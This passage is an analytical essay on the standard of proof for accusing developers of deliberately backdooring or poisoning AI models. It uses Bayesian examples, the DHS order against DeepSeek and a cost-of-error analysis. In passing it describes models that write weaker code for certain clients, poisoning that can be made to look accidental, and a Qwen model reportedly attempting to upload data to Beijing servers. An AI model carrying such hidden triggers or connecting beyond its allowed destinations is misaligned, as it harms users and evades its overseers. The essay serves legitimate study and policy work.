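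It is unclear whether any public body has set a standard of proof for claims of tampering with AI models. NIST's catalogue of attacks excludes accidental flaws, so it applies only after someone has determined that a flaw was deliberate. Directive 203 would apply to an intelligence report about a model, but it governs how analysts reason and write, without specifying how much evidence justifies an accusation.

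### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before testing a model, an investigator thinks there is a 2% chance that someone planted a particular harmful behavior, an 18% chance that the behavior arose by accident, and an 80% chance that it doesn't exist. A test then gives a result that has a probability of 0.8 if the behavior exists, whatever its origin, and 0.05 if it doesn't.

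Bayes' rule says how to update the starting figures. The investigator multiplies each one by the probability of the result under that explanation, then divides by the total so that the new figures add up to 100%. For planting, this gives

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.200 = 8%

| | Planted | Accidental | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% | 18% | 80% |
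| Probability of the test result | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| After the test | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| After an incriminating record | 81% | 15% | 4% |

The test has quadrupled the probability of planting, but planting is still only one-ninth as likely as an accident, as it was before the test. An investigator could truthfully report the fourfold increase in a press release, yet in the terms of Directive 203, planting is "very unlikely" and an accident is "likely".

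More tests of the same kind could eventually rule out the third explanation, but they would leave the ratio of 2 to 18 between the other two unchanged, so they could never raise the probability of planting above 10%.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a different kind of evidence. The investigator obtains an internal record, such as an instruction to weaken code for certain clients, that is 50 times likelier if someone planted the behavior than under either alternative. The calculation is now

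(8 × 50) / (8 × 50 + 72 + 20) = 400 / 492 ≈ 81%

An 81% probability that somebody planted the behavior would satisfy the civil standard for that claim, but probably not the criminal one. The probability that a particular party did it can be lower. Suppose that, if the behavior was planted, the record leaves a 60% chance that the company's leaders were responsible and a 40% chance that an employee acted alone. The probability that the leaders were responsible is then 0.81 × 0.6, or about 49%, just short of the civil standard.

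### What the calculation assumes

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the investigator had started with a 0.2% probability of planting and moved the difference to "no real effect", the same test and the same record would have raised that probability to only about 30%. Starting at 10% would have raised it to 96%. Nobody knows the right starting figure for real models, so two honest investigators could read the same memo and disagree about whether to accuse anyone.

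The figure of 0.05 applies only if the investigator tested one trigger. If they tried 20 and reported the most striking result, the figure would be about 0.64, and the probability that the behavior is real would fall from 80% to about 25%.

The factor of 50 requires a record showing that someone deliberately planted the behavior. An engineer's complaint that the model writes poor code for defense contractors would prove that the company knew about the behavior, but the behavior could still be accidental. An order that nobody carried out would be consistent with there being no real effect. The factor also has to account for forged or misunderstood records. If investigators would find a record of planting in half the cases where someone had planted a behavior, they could find a forged or misunderstood one in at most 1% of other cases for the factor to be at least 50.

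Dependent evidence causes the most serious errors. Investigators can multiply the probabilities of two pieces of evidence, A and B, only if they calculate the second one on the assumption that A has already turned up:

P(A and B | explanation) = P(A | explanation) × P(B | explanation, A)

Suppose a second memo appears that also seems 50 times more likely to exist if the behavior was planted than if it emerged on its own. If the second memo is independent of the first, the probability of planting rises from 81% to 99.5%. If its author only summarized the first memo, the probability stays at 81%, because any forgery or misunderstanding behind the first would also explain the second. Two newspaper articles based on the same anonymous official have the same weakness.

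Test results can depend on each other too. If two teams use the same language model to grade code, and that model marks down any program that mentions Tibet, both will find the same false effect. Treating their results as independent would raise the probability of a real effect from 80% to more than 98%. Using different tasks and different ways of measuring security makes a shared error less likely.

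Pieces of evidence are no longer independent if one influences how an investigator reads another. An investigator who already knows about a gap in code quality may read a vague e-mail about "American military clients" as an instruction to tamper with the model. One precaution is to have someone unaware of the test results read the documents first.

Rid and Buchanan distrust formal calculations of this kind, which they say can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. That is a fair objection to reporting "81%" as a finding. The calculation is more useful for working out what a piece of evidence can support. For instance, it shows that an accuser who has only test results needs a separate reason to think planting was more common than accidents to begin with.

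### Acting without an accusation

Buyers can stop using a model without accusing anyone. In the example, a buyer has an 80% chance of being affected by a real behavior after the first test. Planting accounts for only 8 of those 80 percentage points, but that makes little difference to the buyer's own security.

Buyers can also keep a model and restrict it. *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026) summarizes advice that followed the Qwen upload attempt, including recommendations from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The advice recommends giving AI agents narrow permissions, requiring human supervision of major actions, and letting the software connect only to approved destinations. These precautions work equally well whether the behavior was planted or emerged from training, but they have to suit the problem. For example, cutting off the network would stop an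 upload but would do nothing about insecure code, which a customer might install and connect to the internet later.

The US government took the stronger step with DeepSeek. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order it had issued in July (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The order bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, unless they obtain an exception. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) notes that it also covers products other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

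Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the official reasons at length:

- DeepSeek is a Chinese company with servers in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' infrastructure.
- When someone opens an account on DeepSeek's own service, the company collects personal information and may track the user.
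- Requests typed by government employees or contractors may send sensitive data to China, which could use it as intelligence.
- Outside research found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.
- The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

None of these reasons depends on proof that DeepSeek planted anything. Most concern the company's servers and app, so they wouldn't apply to weights that an agency runs on its own isolated computers. Only the last reason clearly covers the weights, and it describes a possibility. The word "vulnerabilities" also covers accidental flaws. The quoted passages don't mention CrowdStrike's findings about insecure code from DeepSeek-R1.

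The legal basis explains the wording. DHS acted under a 2018 law that created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several departments. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council considers whether a supplier or product creates a national security risk, and that it can use secret as well as public information. *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* lists surveillance, disruption and manipulation among the risks such orders are meant to reduce, and a supplier can create those risks without having done anything wrong.

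DHS may know more than it has published, since it says it also reviewed the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence". But outsiders can't count unseen evidence as support for an accusation that DHS didn't make. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, February 2025) quotes an accusation by Representative Josh Gottheimer, who said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. That claim needs proof that the party was doing so, and the order's reasons don't provide it.

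A lower standard of proof for protective decisions also has dangers. "May contain malware" is true of almost any downloaded model, and Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that some of the department's privacy concerns could also apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. A government that acts on such reasons should be able to explain why it treats one supplier differently. But according to the National Law Review, the first order under the same law, against the software company Acronis AG in September 2025, gave no reason.

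Excluded companies have some protection. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that the council notifies a company of its recommendation and gives it 30 days to reply. The company can also appeal to a federal court within 60 days of learning that an agency has issued the order. The recommendations remain unpublished, so the public usually can't judge how good the reply was.

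### The cost of each mistake

How probable guilt should be before an accusation depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let F be the harm done by a false accusation, M the harm done by failing to accuse someone guilty, and p the probability of guilt. An accusation does more good than harm on average if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that

p > F / (F + M)

The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If accusing an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%, so the 81% in the example would not be enough.

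The same formula works for a buyer, with different losses and with p as the probability that the behavior is real. If keeping a bad model would do five times as much harm as dropping a good one, the buyer should drop the model when p is above 1/6, or about 17%. After the first test, p is already 80%. The same evidence can therefore be strong enough to remove a model from every computer in a company but far too weak to accuse its developer of sabotage.

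A false accusation harms more than the developer's sales. When kernel developers wrongly suspected the University of Minnesota's patches, they had to re-examine a large number that had been submitted in good faith. If investigators blame a developer for text that a stranger planted on the web, they may stop looking, and the same pages could poison other companies' models. Accusers who are wrong are also harder to believe the next time. And if companies learn that anything they disclose about training can be used against them, they will disclose less, which would make the next case harder to solve.

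Missed tampering can be worse. An undetected saboteur keeps their access and can plant something else, perhaps in a model that can do more damage. If the saboteur is an employee, the company may continue to trust them. Customers who accept an innocent explanation may fix the one behavior they know about and leave others in place. For a model used in hospitals or weapons, M could be large enough to justify an accusation at a lower probability than Blackstone's ratio implies.

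Accusers sometimes try to avoid the choice by hinting. A hint does as much damage to the accused as an open accusation but gives them nothing specific to answer. In October 2012 US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described a destructive attack on Saudi Arabia's national oil company, then said a few paragraphs later that Iran was trying to use cyberspace to its advantage. He gave no evidence connecting the two, but the press widely took it as an accusation. Rid and Buchanan contrast this with the 2014 US indictment of five Chinese army officers, which named the victims and described what was stolen and when. They argue that publishing details makes an accusation more credible and lets other experts improve on it.

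A company that finds suspicious behavior can usefully report it without accusing anyone. It can publish its tests, state how probable it considers each explanation, and ask the developer for the specific records that would show which one is correct.

### Does this reward the best saboteurs?

One objection to a high standard is that it benefits the saboteurs we should worry about most. A clumsy saboteur leaves proof of intent, while a skilled one makes the flaw look like a mistake to keep plausible deniability. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states can hide their involvement in intrusions by delegating them to outsiders, which makes it harder to hold the states responsible. A government could similarly have a dataset poisoned by a contractor it can disown.

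Victims can still end sabotage when deniability protects the saboteur from blame. If buyers drop a model because it writes weak code, the attacker loses access to them, however the developer explains the flaw. The UK government restricted Huawei without claiming to have found a backdoor. Sabotage is less attractive when victims can end it without proving anything, even if nobody is punished.

Investigators also identify culprits more often than the objection implies. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that they have attributed much of the significant activity in cyberspace and that states have become better at attribution. Rid and Buchanan add that attackers reliably make mistakes, and an investigator may need to find only one. This is less reassuring for models, because a developer that tampers with its own model holds most of the traces.

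Lowering the standard of proof wouldn't solve that problem. In the example, accusing developers on test results alone would mean blaming nine whose models had gone wrong by accident for every one whose model someone had sabotaged. It also wouldn't identify the skilled saboteurs, because their models would look like the ones that had gone wrong by accident.

A better response is to penalize developers for not having records. US federal courts already do something similar when a party to a lawsuit destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party. Governments and large customers could require developers to keep their training data, change logs and checkpoints, and could refuse to buy from those that don't. A developer that failed to produce the records after a serious incident would then have breached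 a clear duty, and nobody would have to prove its intent.

Such a duty would not completely remove the advantage of deniability. A saboteur can keep perfect records of a dataset that looks innocent, and a foreign developer can ignore the duty if it doesn't need customers in the country that imposes it. Any standard that protects honest developers from accusations they can't disprove will let some guilty parties escape blame.
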